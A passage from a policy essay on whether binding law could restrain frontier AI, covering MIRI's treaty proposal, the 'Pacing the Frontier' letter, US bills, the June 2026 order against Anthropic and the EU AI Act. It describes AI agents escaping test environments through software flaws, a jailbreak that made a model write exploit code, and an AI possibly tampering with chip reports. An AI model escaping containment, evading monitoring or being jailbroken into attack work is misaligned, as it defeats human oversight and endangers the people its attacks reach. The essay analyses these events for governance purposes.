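MIRI wants binding law because it expects alignment to fail. Otto Barten, who works on reducing the risk of human extinction, argued in 2023 that law is necessary even if alignment succeeds. Like Yudkowsky, he reasoned that one safe AI does not stop others from building a dangerous one. A pivotal act was supposed to solve that problem, but Barten saw no sign that the leading developers were planning one.

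Barten could think of only two other solutions. Governments could limit, for as long as necessary, who may build or run advanced AI, or defenders with aligned AI could prove reliably stronger than attackers. He expected attackers to have the advantage. He also thought good enough regulation of hardware or data was more likely than aligning AI in time and then carrying out a successful pivotal act. He called this a personal bet, and admitted that all these solutions look difficult and that their chances are hard to quantify.

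The argument is useful because it does not require pessimism about alignment. Barten pointed out that developers who succeeded at alignment would want rules to stop everyone else from running such systems without safeguards. He considered those rules almost exactly the same as those needed if alignment failed.

The last step of this argument needs more support. If alignment fails, inspectors only have to make sure that nobody trains a system above the limit, but if alignment succeeds, a regulator has to decide which developers may continue. To do that, the regulator needs a way to tell a safe AI from one that only looks safe.

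One participant in the discussion of Barten's essay challenged his pessimism about defence, arguing that an aligned AI with a head start could build so much industry that any later rogue AI would be far outmatched. It could also find software flaws before attackers did, and protect people from engineered germs with physical barriers and sterilisation. On this view, the world needs a permanent ban only if alignment fails. Barten answered that an AI that really served people would have to wait for their permission, and that most people would find such an expansion terrifying. This is a fair objection to relying on rapid expansion, but it doesn't settle who would win if people agreed to it. The disagreement therefore depends on how large a lead the aligned AI would have and how freely its owners could use it.

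### The Pacing the Frontier letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to back international work on tools for pacing automated AI development. They wrote that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than anyone could understand or control. They added that society might need more time, but that competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone.

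The signatories did not yet ask anyone to slow down. That helped them win support from people who disagree about how urgent the danger is, including Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. The number of signatures later reached 1,324, according to Willison (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) quotes an early count, based on rough staff numbers from LinkedIn, in which about 10% of staff at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and DeepMind had signed. Support among senior people was much stronger than these percentages suggest.

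Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Whatever its rivals do, each company does better by racing, even if they would all prefer that everyone slowed down.

A law can change this calculation. Suppose racing is worth an extra G to a company, and a regulator catches violators with probability q and fines them F. The company does better by obeying if the expected fine, q × F, is greater than G. Breaking a voluntary pledge brings little more than embarrassment, so a pledge is likely to fail when G is large. The tools requested in the letter would mostly raise q by making violations easier to detect.

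The employees also had a legal reason to turn to the government. Geoff Penington, a signatory from OpenAI, noted that a coordinated slowdown would raise antitrust problems, because competition law restricts what rival companies may agree among themselves. Even so, the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI asked the companies to act first, calling on them in a September letter to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately (New York State Assembly, 2026). John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, also wanted the laboratories to start designing such mechanisms before the government got involved.

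Critics attacked the letter for opposite reasons. Nate Soares of MIRI thought it too soft. Its opening called a better future "not guaranteed", and he objected to that wording when experts disagree about whether AI has a modest or an overwhelming chance of destroying civilisation. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he wrote, someone would close it at once. He also doubted that security measures or oversight would restrain a machine that can improve itself, and would have asked for an option to stop. Mowshowitz preferred that request but thought many people would not have signed a letter that included the word "stop".

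Other critics suspected the motives behind the letter. Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports the charge that leading companies had lost ground and wanted regulation to change the rules in their favour. This is hard to test, because a freeze would slow the leaders' growth but also protect their lead. Tim Fist, a policy researcher, pointed out that the letter did not specify what form an intervention would take and offered lawmakers no conclusive evidence of the risk. A reader of Mowshowitz's newsletter expected the letter to have as little effect on the government as physicists' letters against nuclear weapons had.

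The letter's strongest support for binding law is its signatories' testimony about incentives, since they work inside the competition they describe. The letter is much weaker as a commitment, because none of them promised to stop work if the government did nothing.

### The bills in Congress

Members of the House introduced two relevant bills on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The broader one, the FRONTIER Act, came from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, who had also written the draft that Dillingham criticised. According to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), it would require independent audits, incident reports and risk management plans, with duties that depend on a developer's size. It would also replace varying state rules on transparency, auditing and reporting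 with one national standard, so its effect depends partly on what the states would otherwise have required.

The Center for AI Safety adds that the government could suspend the "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Including "internal use" covers the stage that Dillingham said the law was missing. But the July attack did limited damage, and officials might not have recognised it as an imminent catastrophe while it was happening. Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted to go further and in August sought to add language on containment, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*.

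The AI Kill Switch Act is narrower. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a developer to slow or shut down an AI system that can cause catastrophic harm, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model whose training used more than $100 million worth of computing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. That article describes the shutdown power as applying when a deployed model causes catastrophic harm. If that is right, the power might not have covered the unreleased model behind most of the July attack.

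The attack did not inspire the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) either, though the bill's sponsors cited the attack. The draft is stamped 13 July, eight days before OpenAI told the public what had happened. The incident gave Lieu an argument for urgency, and by August he was saying Congress needed to pass the bill before the end of the year.

Congress moved slowly. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the bill was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. In the Senate, John Kennedy was about to introduce his own kill switch bill, Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence and Josh Hawley had a safety bill, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy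 will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on any of them. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to President Trump's opposition to regulation.

The November elections may have improved the prospects for such laws. Smith (2026) wrote in December, in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, that the results could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Bills that do not pass before the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Even if all of these House bills passed, none would impose the worldwide halt that is MIRI's central demand.

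### Rival states

A government can punish a company that breaks national law, but no higher authority can punish the United States or China. In the terms used earlier, F would have to be sanctions or force, and q would depend on the inspections each country allowed the other to carry out. Koonin's doubts about verification apply fully here.

Yudkowsky answers by pointing to the history of nuclear weapons. In the 1940s and 1950s, many people expected every country to build its own arsenal, and some thought only a world dictatorship could prevent it. The United States and the Soviet Union hated each other but worked together to slow the spread of these weapons, because leaders on both sides expected to suffer in a nuclear war. He argues that governments would have the same reason to cooperate if they understood superintelligence.

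The precedent is good evidence that enemies can enforce limits together when both are afraid, but governments have yet to show that they fear AI in this way. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China called the American push for pacing a "Cold War tactic". The US position is no more promising while the president opposes even domestic rules. Dean Ball, who signed the letter, thinks an agreement could start with the United States and China alone and add countries that they can influence. Fewer countries would then have to negotiate at first, but these two have the most to lose by falling behind.

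Yudkowsky's own premises also weaken the comparison with nuclear non-proliferation, which only partly succeeded. North Korea, his example of a country that might defy an AI treaty, has around fifty nuclear bombs by his account. The world has survived that failure, but he believes it would not survive one unaligned superintelligence. An AI treaty that worked as well as the nuclear one might delay superintelligence by decades, but it would not meet the standard he sets.

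### Concentration of power

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has argued that it is dangerous to believe an "extreme concentration of power" is the only safe path. He has a commercial interest in lighter rules, and his chief scientist signed the letter, but the worry does not depend on his motives. Whoever supervised the world's advanced chips would decide who may use the most powerful technology available, and for what.

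Yudkowsky replies that nuclear controls did not require everyone on Earth to obey the International Atomic Energy Agency in daily life. He argues that a ban on smuggling chips and spending billions of dollars on an illegal data centre would add very little to what nearly everybody is already forbidden to do. This argument is persuasive while training a dangerous AI costs billions of dollars, but it becomes less so as algorithms improve and the cap falls. If people could one day train a dangerous AI on ordinary computers linked over the internet, inspectors would have to watch ordinary computers, and even some supporters of a ban consider that authoritarian.

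Another objection came from a participant in the discussion of Barten's essay, who argued that a regime able to guarantee forever that nobody builds such an AI would have to be more stable than any state in history. If a bad government captured it, people might never get rid of that government. Barten answers that he would lift the ban once developers could prove their systems safe, and that restricting some industries and researchers is not unusual. Such a ban would not need as permanent a regime, but somebody would still have to decide when the proof was good enough.

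In defending law, Yudkowsky also assumes that people can predict the state's use of force. He acknowledges that this isn't true in every country. The June order against Anthropic's Fable model shows how abruptly even an established democracy can use its powers over AI.

### The risk of war

Yudkowsky is unusually direct about enforcement. If North Korea stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, he would have diplomats explain that this terrified the United States and China, and that they would destroy the data centre with conventional weapons if North Korea did not shut it down. He doubts that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, since that would end badly for its rulers, but he does not think the possibility should stop the other countries from acting. He rejects any first use of nuclear weapons by the countries defending the treaty.

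Yudkowsky states the threat plainly because he thinks vague threats cause wars. On one view of 1939, Hitler invaded Poland partly because he mistook Britain's polite warnings for weakness, and Yudkowsky suggests that Saddam Hussein similarly misread diplomatic signals before invading Kuwait in 1990. Clear warnings would make such misreadings less likely, but they would do less to prevent mistaken accusations, which are a serious risk if Koonin is right about how little anyone can tell from outside a data centre.

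North Korea is also the easier case, because the example puts the United States and China on the same side against a much weaker country. If one of those two broke the treaty, the other would have to choose between attacking a nuclear power and letting the agreement collapse. In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote that nuclear-armed allies should run some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. Someone who shares his near-certainty about extinction can defend that position, but a person who puts the danger at a few per cent may reasonably prefer a weaker treaty that relies on inspections and sanctions, because a war could itself kill hundreds of millions of people.

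## What failed containment can show about regulation

Every plan for binding law assumes that a legal restriction can last. Supporters of a pivotal act and people who call regulation futile both doubt this. Their main reasons have little to do with containment, but the events of 2026 made their doubt easier to share.

Showing that restriction will not last takes more evidence than the failure of isolation. Developers chose how far to isolate their systems and could change their minds at any time, whereas a law binds them whether or not they still agree with it.

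### What each failure implies for a law

Developers never isolated their products, and no law required them to. When companies do something profitable and legal, they reveal little about what they would do if it were illegal. Factories poured waste into rivers for as long as it was legal, but that couldn't have shown whether a ban would work.

The loosening of limits is more informative. The people who found a limit inconvenient were usually the people who could lift it, as when OpenAI kept a link open so that its agents could install software. Under a law, the company bears the inconvenience but an official decides whether the limit stays. Companies can still ask for exemptions, though, and officials may depend on them for facts. A rule that let each developer certify its own isolation would again let those inconvenienced by a limit decide whether to keep it, and the rule would probably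 weaken in the same way.

The breaches during tests are evidence about the strength of technical barriers. OpenAI's agents got out through flaws in a package service, but a model can't use a software flaw to escape a ban on training it, because the ban applies to the company before the model exists. The breaches do count against laws that rely on barriers. If a statute required developers to seal off dangerous tests, unknown flaws would still let some models out. Contractors would still misconfigure some environments, though probably less often if mistakes led to fines. A treaty that relied on software inside chips to report what the chips were computing would have a similar weakness, because a capable AI might tamper with the reports.

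### An example with invented numbers

A short calculation makes the difference between these kinds of evidence clearer. All the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that enforced law would keep AI developers within limits ("law works") and that it would not ("law fails"). They then learn that companies under no legal duty dropped isolation. They would have expected this with probability 0.90 if law works and 0.95 if law fails. By Bayes' rule, the probability that law fails becomes

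0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 0.51.

The news barely changes their mind, because they expected it either way. Watching how companies respond to an actual ban would teach them much more:

| Observation | Probability if law works | Probability if law fails | Resulting belief that law fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unregulated companies drop isolation | 0.90 | 0.95 | 51% |
| Companies evade an actual ban | 0.2 | 0.6 | 75% |
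| Companies obey an actual ban | 0.8 | 0.4 | 33% |

The ratio between the two probabilities determines how far the belief moves. The ratio is about 1.06 for dropping isolation and 3 for evading a ban, so around twenty independent observations of companies dropping isolation would match one case of evasion. Real developers' choices were far from independent, since the developers sold competing products in the same market.

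Someone who thinks regulation is futile could dispute the 0.90. They could argue that law would fail because commercial pressure is overwhelming, and that in a world where law works, the pressure would be weaker and more companies would have kept their products isolated. Lowering 0.90 to 0.60 raises the result to 61%, which is a noticeable shift, but justifying the lower figure requires an argument that the pressure on companies also affects governments.

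### Whether anyone demanded containment

In 2023 a commenter on an online forum retold the history of the AI box as a comic dialogue. In the dialogue, Yudkowsky warns that AI will kill everyone, some optimists suggest putting it in a box, and he explains why the box would fail. Twenty years later the optimists agree with him and do not bother with a box, which horrifies the people worried about AI.

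The commenter thought Yudkowsky had been right about boxing, but wondered whether a strong campaign for it would have made OpenAI more reluctant to connect its models to the internet, perhaps delaying ChatGPT's plugins by a year or two. They admitted that nobody can know, but found it strange to complain that boxing had not happened when nobody had asked for it.

This is unfair to the specialists who did ask for containers, such as Babcock and colleagues in 2017, although they mainly wanted them for testing. The dialogue also implies that critics persuaded builders to give up on boxes, but there is little sign of that. OpenAI's researchers justified WebGPT's web access by pointing to its limits, not by arguing that boxes were useless. Customers value a chatbot more if it can look things up, so companies would probably have connected their models even if Yudkowsky had never written about boxes.

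Another participant described a more specific missed chance. A year earlier, they had proposed training an AI on data with no information about humans or computers, testing it in a sandbox, and selling only products that people could check, such as games and art. Alignment researchers could have studied the system in the meantime. People worried about AI had replied that this would gain only a little time, because a vastly superhuman AI would see through the simulation and hide something dangerous in the products. Some months later, by this participant's account, the same people thought the compromise sounded reasonable compared with what the companies were doing.

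That is one side's memory of a conversation, and the plan also had problems. One commenter asked whether the AI could work out from the rest of its data that humans exist, and another expected companies to resist anything that made their models less capable. But the early critics had judged the plan by whether it would contain the strongest imaginable AI, when the systems that needed containing in 2023 were much weaker. As a third participant complained, people had attacked a possible plan for not being perfect, although an imperfect barrier might have slowed things down or provided warnings.

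For commercial products, then, it is more accurate to say that nobody with power demanded containment than that containment failed. The same could happen with legal regulation if enough people believe regulation is hopeless. In another invented example, each of two states gains 3 if both restrain AI, loses 1 if it restrains AI alone, and gets 0 if it does nothing. Restraint is worthwhile for a state only if it thinks the other has more than a one in four chance of joining. If experts persuade both governments that the chance is one in five, neither joins and the experts turn out to be right. If both governments had believed it was one in three, both would have joined. The example leaves out the gain from cheating, which Koonin considers a major obstacle.

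Some anecdotal evidence suggests that pessimism has this effect. One advocate of regulation complained that researchers who had pushed for laws two years earlier were now recommending ethical guidelines, industry standards and public-private partnerships. The advocate gave no names or numbers, and the researchers may simply have judged correctly what was politically possible.

Changing people's beliefs also won't remove every obstacle to regulation. A model that people have already downloaded will stay on their computers whatever anyone thinks about regulation. But the feeling that global rules are impossible, which Schneier mentions, is part of what makes them hard to achieve.

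### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

Governments have now imposed some legal restrictions on AI, and these are better evidence about law than anything developers did voluntarily. The most dramatic restriction began three days after Anthropic released two versions of its strongest model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had heavy safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to selected partners for defensive security work.

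According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a directive at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. It could not sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone within hours.

The government was reacting to a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein quotes David Sacks's description of the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks also said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem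 or withdraw the model. Anthropic answered that the vulnerabilities were minor. It later reported that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including a much weaker Claude model and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

Rozenshtein says that the United States had never enforced export controls on access to an AI model. The Commerce Department used a letter telling a single company that it needed a licence. Such letters take effect immediately and require no public consultation. The legal basis was uncertain. Export rules cover the release of controlled technology to foreigners, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a Fable user receives only answers, not the model's parameters or source code. The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence uses in certain countries, but the letter applied to foreigners from every country. A lawsuit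 filed on 23 June challenged the order on these grounds.

The dispute ended before any court decided it. The government let some US organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to important new models, as well as computing power for joint research.

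The order affected OpenAI too. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, and the government did not approve a broad launch until July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls this de facto licensing, although an executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary review and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. The administration finished a framework for these reviews in August but kept it secret. It had still not published the framework by mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

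Many critics thought the order hurt defenders. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed a protest letter organised by Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had seen Amazon's findings, said any fix would make the model less useful for defence.

Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, argued that an export control works only on something that exists in one place. His *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* cited a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack in two of ten tries and an earlier version of Mythos completed it in three. He allowed that the order could provide "friction and time", but not safety. Mozilla had an interest in keeping access, since it had used the earlier Mythos to find and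 fix 271 bugs in one release of Firefox.

Other objections concerned how the government made its decision. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get permission for a release. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could use such secret powers to favour a company he had invested in, or to give his party early access to a model before an election. In August five senators demanded an explanation in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). They feared that customers who could not rely on American models would switch to Chinese ones, and noted that one Chinese laboratory's share price had roughly doubled after the order.

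The senators, the Center for American Progress and Anthropic all wanted Congress to replace these improvised powers with a proper statute. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process. Their objections are therefore poor support for having no regulation.

The order is strong evidence that governments can make a leading AI company stop. Anthropic obeyed the same day, although it disagreed and the legal basis was doubtful, and OpenAI then restricted a model that the order did not cover. This resembles the bottom row of the table, but the update should be smaller than shown there. A large American company with a lot to lose would probably obey its own government even if law failed for other reasons, such as foreign competition.

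The order also did nothing about similar skills in other models, as Krikorian said. It restricted who could use a model Anthropic had already built, so it is little evidence about the effects of a limit on training. It would not have prevented the July attack, which came from inside a developer's own tests. Eighteen days is also too short to show how well users and rivals would have got around a lasting ban.

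### The European Union's bans and delays

The European Union's AI Act has lasted longer, but EU legislators have already changed it. It entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. According to the law firm CMS, the Act's bans on certain uses of AI have been enforceable since February 2025, and its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the European Commission and national authorities started enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026. From that date, chatbots also had to tell people they were dealing with an AI, and deepfakes needed a label.

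Another large part of the Act was due to apply on the same day. It sets duties for "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Six days before the deadline, an amendment took effect that postponed these duties until December 2027, or until August 2028 for some other high-risk systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to mistake the delay for a general pause in regulation.

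CMS attributes the delay to late technical standards and guidance, and to countries being slow to set up enforcement authorities. Politics also played a part. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) presents the amendment as part of a campaign to make Europe more competitive. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* mentions reports of significant pressure from the Trump administration. According to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*, AI in machinery was exempted from overlapping rules after lobbying by the German chancellor.

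The same amendment also made the Act stricter by banning AI systems that create intimate images of people without their consent or generate child sexual abuse material. Those bans have applied since 2 December 2026.

Legislators thus postponed duties that would have cost many ordinary businesses money, while adding bans on products that few people would publicly defend. A limit on frontier training would be expensive for powerful companies, so in this respect it looks more like the postponed duties. Legislators did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models, which apply to some of the richest companies in the world, but those rules are fairly mild and do not stop anyone from training a more capable model.

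The high-risk duties had not started when legislators delayed them, so the delay is not an example of companies evading a law. It is closer to the way developers loosened their own limits, except that legislators acted in public, set new dates and can vote again. In their Regulatory Review article, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser consider such revisions a strength and reject the idea that a society gets only one chance to regulate AI. Yudkowsky would find this less reassuring because he thinks a single gap in the rules could be fatal.

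### The same pressures on legislators

The best argument for expecting regulation to fail as containment did is that governments want much of what companies want. Governments seek economic growth and military power, and they fear falling behind other countries. Developers abandoned their voluntary caution because of competition, and similar pressures might lead legislators to weaken a law, postpone it or never pass it.

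The US executive order of 2 June fits this account. According to The Next Web, AI companies had argued that compulsory testing would slow innovation and disadvantage them against Chinese competitors. The final order made participation voluntary. Tom's Hardware reports that under the order the government asks for up to 30 days of early access to new models, down from 90 in a draft that President Trump abandoned in May.

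The end of the action against Fable is also consistent with this. Rozenshtein had predicted that the government would want to settle quickly because a long ban could damage confidence in the American AI industry. Tech Brew's *Anthropic's top models are back* notes that the government lifted the ban just as a Chinese model matched a leading American one on important cybersecurity benchmarks. The timing may be a coincidence, since Anthropic had also fixed the reported problem. But even the senators who wanted a statute argued for it partly as a way to stay ahead of China.

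This is a reasonable argument for using about 0.60 instead of 0.90 in the earlier calculation. It uses the history of AI products to gauge the strength of commercial pressure, without assuming that a law is just another form of containment.

But if a law makes every company in the country follow the same rule, obeying it puts a company at much less of a disadvantage against domestic rivals. Foreign rivals remain a problem, and states have no common lawmaker. The argument from shared incentives is therefore stronger against a worldwide treaty than against national rules for a handful of large developers.

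Officials also respond to fear. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the June order a remarkable contrast with the administration's earlier hands-off policy. In May 2025 the administration had announced that it would drop export controls on AI, saying they would have stifled innovation. On 2 June 2026 it chose a voluntary review, and ten days later it forced Anthropic, a leading American company, to withdraw its best models. Competition with China had not eased in those ten days, but officials now believed they had seen a specific danger. Anthropic produced a fix within weeks, so it is still unknown how long the government would hold back a valuable model if its developer could not fix the danger.

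## Whether partial or temporary restriction is worth having

A restriction that lapses after a year, or that binds only some developers, may still do some good. Yudkowsky and Schneier want opposite policies, but both leave little room for this possibility. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky contrasts AI with causes in which partial success helps. People who stop one coal-fired power plant leave a little less carbon dioxide in the air, so the benefit is roughly proportional to their effort. He expects that stopping 5% of AI research would only delay extinction, and by less than 5%, because researchers work in parallel and losing a few of them barely slows the rest.

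Schneier similarly dismisses a short lead. In his essay on the July attack, he writes that any technical advantage the American companies have is now "only a few months' worth", then calls every attempt at control futile. He had been more open to delay in June.

They share the premise that a restriction is worth having only if it holds everywhere and permanently. Someone who accepts this premise can demand a worldwide treaty, as Yudkowsky does, hope for a pivotal act that stops every rival, or give up on control. Whether the premise is true depends on how the danger arises.

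### Ten builders or one

Two simple models show the difference. All the numbers in them are invented.

In the first model, ten companies are building powerful AI, and each has an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe every year. Over five years, that makes fifty chances of a catastrophe, so the probability that none occurs is 0.95^50, or about 8%. If a law stops nine of the companies, five chances remain, and the probability rises to 0.95^5, or about 77%.

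| Builders stopped | Chance of no catastrophe in five years |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8% |
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 28% |
| 9 | 77% |
| 10 | 100% |

Stopping one builder adds only about two percentage points to the chance of avoiding catastrophe, so Yudkowsky is right that a small restriction changes the odds very little, even in this case. But if the catastrophe would kill everyone, two points still matter a great deal.

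In the model, the remaining builder carries on as before, but it might hire the other companies' researchers and buy their chips. If that raised its yearly risk from 5% to 20%, the chance of getting through five years would fall from 77% to 33%, still four times the chance with no law. The law would make no difference only if the remaining builder's yearly risk rose to about 40%.

The risks from different developers may not be independent. Developers copy one another's methods, and one contractor's tests led to incidents at four of them in 2026. If ten developers shared a flaw that would cause a catastrophe at every company or at none, stopping nine of them would not reduce the risk.

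In the second model, the danger begins at a threshold of capability, and whoever reaches it is certain to cause the catastrophe. Ten builders would get there in five years, and one would take seven. Stopping nine of the ten would therefore only delay the catastrophe by two years. Those years would still matter to the people who lived them, and someone might use them to change the outcome. If each extra year brought a 3% chance of a reliable alignment method or an effective treaty, two years would bring a chance of about 6%.

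The two models are more alike than they seem, because partial restriction delays the risk in both. In the first, one remaining builder also brings the chance of safety down to 8% over fifty years, so stopping the other nine spreads the same risk over ten times as long. The delay is 45 years in the first model and two years in the second.

Yudkowsky assumes the second model. He expects any superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone, so the number of builders mainly affects when that happens. Schneier thinks of hacking skill in a similar way, though he isn't predicting extinction. He expects everyone to have that skill within months, whatever the United States does. Dillingham and the sponsors of the bills in Congress are closer to the first model, in which fewer unsupervised tests mean fewer accidents.

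The incidents of 2026 fit the first model better. Each began with a particular mistake in a particular test, and most tests ran without incident. But we can't infer from them whether more capable AI will bring the kind of threshold Yudkowsky fears. A person can reasonably use the first model for today's accidents and the second for superintelligence.

### When a low chance of success is enough

The earlier test of whether to attempt a restriction compared its cost with its chance of working times the harm it would prevent. That test assumed that a failed restriction brings no benefit. A fuller version is to attempt the restriction if

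pB + (1 − p)b > C

where p is the probability that it holds, B is the benefit if it holds, b is the benefit if it fails, and C is the cost of trying.

Suppose a restriction has only a 10% chance of holding, would be worth 100 if it held, and costs 8. Whether it is worth attempting then depends on what happens if it fails:

| Benefit if it fails (b) | Expected benefit at p = 10% | Worth a cost of 8? | Lowest p that justifies trying |
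|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14.5 | Yes | 3% |
| 0 | 10 | Yes | 8% |
| −10 | 1 | No | 16% |

The chance of success is the same in every row, so a low p alone does not justify abstaining. If b is greater than C, a restriction is worth attempting even if it is sure to fail. Opponents therefore have to argue that C is high or b is negative, for example because a failed restriction has weakened defenders or given officials powers they abuse. Supporters can point to benefits that outlast the restriction, such as the repair of software flaws while it held.

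The rule is too permissive when B is the survival of humanity, because almost any plan then passes, including a pivotal act or a war over a data centre. Those plans can fail catastrophically, so b has to include that possibility as a very large negative number. The rule also compares a restriction only with doing nothing. If the same money and political effort could achieve more elsewhere, C should include that loss.

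### How far open-weight models trail

When a company or government limits access to a model, the limit loses much of its effect once somebody publishes an open-weight model with the same abilities. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated how long that takes for hacking skills. Researchers gave models five attempts at each of 70 separate tasks, such as finding software flaws and breaking cryptography. They also had the models attack simulated company networks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the separate tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, and on the networks it matched one released almost seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months.

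Kimi K3, Schneier's example of a free model that rivals the American ones, was further behind than he suggested. In a joint test by the British and American institutes (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026), it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a network attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. Researchers also asked the models to exploit 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The most serious result was running arbitrary code, which the best models achieved for 20 flaws on average and Kimi K3 for none. But Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

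Other estimates of the lag vary with the test. *Open-weight models*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that the best open-weight model trailed by six to seven months on hacking in October 2026. On a broader index of abilities, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January. The US government's testers put another Chinese model about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

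Part of the disagreement comes from whether the test data are public. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of eight to ten months where the data are private but only four to six where they are public. Developers can train for public tests, deliberately or not, so the private figure is probably closer to the truth. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one public hacking benchmark, although Epoch AI placed the same model six to seven months behind. Training for public tests may help explain that result.

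All these estimates count from the day a closed model goes on sale. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, OpenAI and Anthropic very likely have far better models in-house, which they often take months to release. Their real lead is therefore longer than estimated. This longer lead matters for the danger of internal tests, since an unreleased model did most of the damage in July.

Schneier's "few months" is thus roughly right, but the same lag is a larger gap in capability when AI improves quickly. According to The Decoder, Lyptus Research estimates that the length of hacking tasks models can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Lyptus also estimates that open-weight models are about 5.7 months behind, which means they can handle tasks about half as long. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz guesses that the model is about six months behind. He says this is fewer months than before, but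 that more progress now happens in each month.

### How fast the price falls

A limit on training works differently, because builders with less money have to wait until they can afford the same capability. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) collects estimates of how fast training becomes more efficient and less expensive. One study found that language models' training efficiency doubled about every 8.4 months, though the data were consistent with anything from 5.3 to 13 months. A think tank projected that the cost of training a model to a given level would fall about a thousandfold in five years, or roughly fourfold each year.

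At that rate, a $100 million training run would cost about $25 million after a year and $100,000 after five. A builder who can spend only a hundredth as much as the leader would reach the leader's present level in a little over three years. A fixed cap on computing power would therefore protect people for a few years at most. Kembery cautions that progress might slow, in which case the cap would protect people for longer.

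The price of running a model can fall even faster. AISI compared pairs of models on the cost of tasks that both models solved every time. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, and GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. Two pairs are too few to estimate a yearly rate, and the tasks were easy for the models. But the results suggest that once an open-weight model has caught up, price will not deter attackers for long.

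Limits on access to existing models can cause a delay of months, while limits on training might delay poorer developers by a few years. Neither does much to slow a rival state that can afford the chips and ignores the rules.

### What defenders did with the time

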